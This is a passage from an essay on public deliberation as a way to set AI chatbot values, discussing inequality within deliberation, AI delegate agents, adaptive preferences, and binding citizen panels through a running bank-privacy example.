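Steingrüber and Baum have doubts about democratic approaches. They think the best argument for these approaches is that a company coerces users if it imposes values on them that they don't share. But if an AI assistant refuses to order meat, a user who can easily buy it another way is no more coerced than a customer of a vegan shop. The refusal becomes coercive only if the assistant is the standard way to shop. So it might be enough to ensure that people can choose between assistants with different values, which experts could then design without asking the public.

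This is a good argument for competition, but it depends on assistants differing, and Zhang, Milli and their co-authors found that 21 leading models all leaned towards the same values. The argument also applies only to users. The father isn't using a chatbot, so he can't protect himself by switching to another one.

They also object that any democratic process needs rules about who may vote or speak, and that if some of the people affected reasonably reject those rules, the process can't justify itself. That is true, but a committee of experts also needs rules for choosing its members, and critics can reject those too, so the problem gives no reason to prefer the experts. Organisers can reduce it by letting participants revise the rules as they go, as long as they start with an acceptable set.

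The other objection is harder to answer. People who disagree deeply may agree only on a "lowest common normative denominator", too thin to guide a model. The 72.3 per cent threshold in Anthropic's exercise illustrates the danger. If organisers let a majority settle contested questions after discussion, the majority would be imposing its values on everyone else, which the process was supposed to avoid. Steingrüber and Baum suggest combining expert judgment with public participation and safeguards against monopoly. In the father's case, experts could explain bank fraud and the public could decide how much privacy to give up to prevent it.

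### Inequality inside the discussion

Lynn Sanders argued in *Against Deliberation* (1997) that discussion tends to amplify people who already have status. Sanders cited research on American juries which found that men and better-off jurors talked more and were more likely to become foremen. The philosopher Iris Marion Young argued that the usual standards of good argument favour calm, general and well-ordered speech, which educated people have practised. Someone who angrily describes her son taking her savings may therefore make little impression, even if she has the most relevant knowledge.

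Even a perfectly representative sample doesn't prevent this. Suppose 1,000 people meet in 100 groups of ten, and 55 per cent of them begin by thinking the answer about the bank account is harmful. Each group has one confident speaker who, without offering any new facts, persuades two of the people who disagree. Suppose also that 80 of these speakers think the answer is harmless and 20 think it is harmful, perhaps because confident speakers are often people who already manage their relatives' affairs. They persuade 160 people that the answer is harmless and 40 that it is harmful, so the number who think it harmful falls from 550 to 430, which is no longer a majority.

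Organisers can check whether groups moved towards the view of their most confident member. If the arguments had changed people's minds, most groups would have moved in the same direction, regardless of who talked most. In the example, the groups followed their most confident members, 80 moving one way and 20 the other.

Facilitation is the simplest remedy for unequal participation. STELA's moderators made sure that people took turns, and software may be able to do some of this. *Conversational agents enhance women's contribution in online debates* examines the use of such software in Afghanistan. A facilitator can share out speaking time but can't make others take a speaker seriously, so Young wanted deliberation to include stories and emotional appeals as well as formal argument. Organisers can also collect final judgments privately, so that nobody has to contradict a forceful participant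 in public.

Another remedy is to let disadvantaged groups meet separately before they join a wider discussion. The political theorist Nancy Fraser argued in 1990 that marginalised groups have often used such spaces to work out what they think and find words for it. Standpoint theory likewise holds that insight comes partly from reflecting with others. STELA's separate groups raised different concerns. Latino participants objected to the term "illegal aliens", and women pointed out that an answer about the wage gap ignored women who don't have children. But the researchers never brought the four groups together, so we can't tell from the study whether those concerns would have survived a general meeting. People who meet only with others like themselves may also reinforce one another's mistakes.

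Holding the discussion in writing keeps loud speakers from dominating but favours fluent writers. The Habermas machine initially weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to the size of each group, then gave minority opinions more than proportional weight after the round of criticism. The extra weight could be a welcome correction or an unfair advantage, depending on the minority.

AI delegates might let people who can't spare a weekend take part. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Prabhu (2026) tested, with 746 participants, agents that negotiate over AI policy on behalf of individuals. Most people would still have preferred to take part themselves, but they liked the agents more than giving their opinions to a single AI model. The agents closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between that method and taking part directly, and 82 per cent of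 the gap in perceived fairness.

Sanders's problem reappeared among the agents, as those instructed to be more verbose or less cooperative had more influence over the policy. A person who knows how to write a pushy prompt could therefore outweigh someone who asks their agent to be reasonable. A length limit would be easy to impose on software and would deal with the verbosity. Stubbornness is harder to regulate, because an agent that refuses to compromise may be representing its owner faithfully.

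### Correcting preferences or replacing them

An 80-year-old woman whose children have handled her money for years sees nothing wrong with the chatbot's answer. In her discussion group, another pensioner says that his bank lets his daughter see his statements with his permission, which he can withdraw at any time. She now thinks the answer is harmful. If she had accepted secrecy only because she no longer expected to be asked, deliberation has corrected an adaptive preference by showing her a better option.

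But the rest of her group may have been younger people who talked at length about independence, and she may have gone along with them to avoid seeming weak. In that case their preference has replaced hers, though the final questionnaire would look the same either way.

The organisers could ask her again in private a month later, along with what changed her mind. If she mentions the bank's permission scheme and still wants to be asked, she has a reason of her own. They could also compare her with people in similar circumstances in other groups. If those people changed their minds only when their groups had younger majorities, social pressure is the more likely explanation. Discussion can leave an adaptive preference unchanged, since people who all expect little may agree with one another.

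The more deliberation corrects its participants' views, the less they resemble the people they stand for. Suppose that 500 people deliberate, and the share who call the answer harmful rises from 55 to 80 per cent. The rest of the public, who did not deliberate, stay at 55. Researchers can measure this difference with a control group. In Meta's 2024 forum, about 900 people in five countries deliberated while about 1,000 others only filled in the surveys, according to Stanford FSI's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*.

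The 80 per cent figure is good evidence of informed preferences, because it suggests what the public would think if everyone had the same opportunity to learn. Ordinary labels can't provide that evidence, but the figure still doesn't show that the public has agreed to anything. Citizens accept that legislators know more than they do about most bills, but they can vote legislators out. They had no part in setting up the panel of 500 and can't dismiss it.

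### Making the result bind

British Columbia used a referendum to connect a panel with the wider public. In 2004 a citizens' assembly of 160 people, chosen largely by lot, spent most of a year studying voting systems. The government had promised in advance to put the assembly's recommendation to a referendum, so politicians could not ignore it, and people who had never attended a meeting made the final decision. In 2005, 57.7 per cent of voters supported the recommendation, short of the 60 per cent the government had required, so the old system stayed.

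An AI company can't hold a referendum on every prompt, but it could make a similar promise about a few important questions. It would have to fix the questions in advance and let an outsider check that it complied, as it would with a pool of annotators. It would also have to list every ground on which it could refuse, such as a conflict with the law or a demonstrated danger. The company would probably want broad safety grounds for refusal, and OpenAI's worry about mass manipulation shows that some are justified. But the promise would be worth little if the company alone judged when those grounds applied.

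Several critics think AI companies should not run public deliberation themselves. In *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, Moats and Ganguly (2025) review an OpenAI programme that paid ten teams to design methods of public participation, and they encourage alternatives from outside the technology industry. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) calls for a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. Independence would stop a company from choosing convenient questions, but it would also leave the assembly unable to enforce its answers unless companies agreed to them or governments made them law.

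A company's promise to follow a panel's decisions would bind only the company, as would its consent to annotators' authority. Suppose the panel decides whether the company's chatbot should keep explaining how to read a parent's bank statements in secret. If the panel decides against it, the company must stop, but a daughter who wants to read her father's statements loses only one source of instructions. If the panel decides in favor, the company may have to provide the instructions, but she still needs her father's permission to use his password.
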